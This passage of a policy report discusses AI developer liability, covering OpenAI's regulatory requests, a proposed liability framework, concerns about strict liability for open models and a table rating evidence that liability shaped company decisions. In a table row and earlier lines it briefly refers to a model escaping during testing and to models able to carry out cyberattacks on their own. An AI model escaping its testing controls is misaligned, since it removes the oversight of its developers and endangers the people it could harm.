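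In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the cost of complying could give established companies a "moat" against smaller rivals, but accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs. OpenAI made its request to California about ten days before the legislative session ended, and no amendment seems to have followed.

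A developer can want less liability and more regulation without contradicting itself, since one that already monitors its tests would pay little more under the stricter law.

Stanciuc reports that after the break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That would be a large change from the company's position in April, though much would depend on details such as whether a developer would pay regardless of fault and whether a federal rule would replace stricter state ones. No bill based on the idea seems to have appeared.

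Support for strict liability has grown, but Kahn warns that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Developers can't monitor what people do with their copies of an open model, so they might stop releasing open models if they had to pay for every attack that used one. Kahn also worries that AI companies might start competing with their own customers. If a developer has to pay for accidents in other firms' health apps, for example, it may prefer to run its own health app and keep the profit too.

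### How strong the evidence is

The last column of the table rates the evidence that liability influenced each decision, not whether the decision made anyone safer.

| Response | Case | Where it applied | Likeliest causes | Evidence that liability mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single version | OpenAI's parental controls, 2025 | Worldwide | A lawsuit over a death, publicity | Moderate |
| Single version, with a delay in the EU | OpenAI's age prediction, 2026 | Worldwide, planned later for the EU | Pressure over child safety, plans for adult content | Weak |
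| One rule, enforced unevenly | Character.AI's limits on under-18s, 2025–26 | Worldwide on paper; age checks first in the US | US lawsuits and officials; a regulator in Australia | Moderate in the US, very weak in Australia |
| Withholding | Chub AI's withdrawal, after a notice in 2025 | Australia | A regulator's questions | Very weak |
| Withholding | Apple's AI features and Meta's Llama 3.2, 2024 | EU | Competition and privacy law | Very weak |
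| Withholding | ChatGPT's health features, 2026 | Everywhere outside the US | Privacy and medical device law, connections to US hospitals | Weak |
| Safer testing | OpenAI's new controls after the break-in, 2026 | Wherever an escaped model could do harm | The break-in itself, publicity, government pressure | Weak |
| Lobbying for less liability | OpenAI's support for SB 3444, 2026 | Illinois | The prospect of very large claims | Strong |
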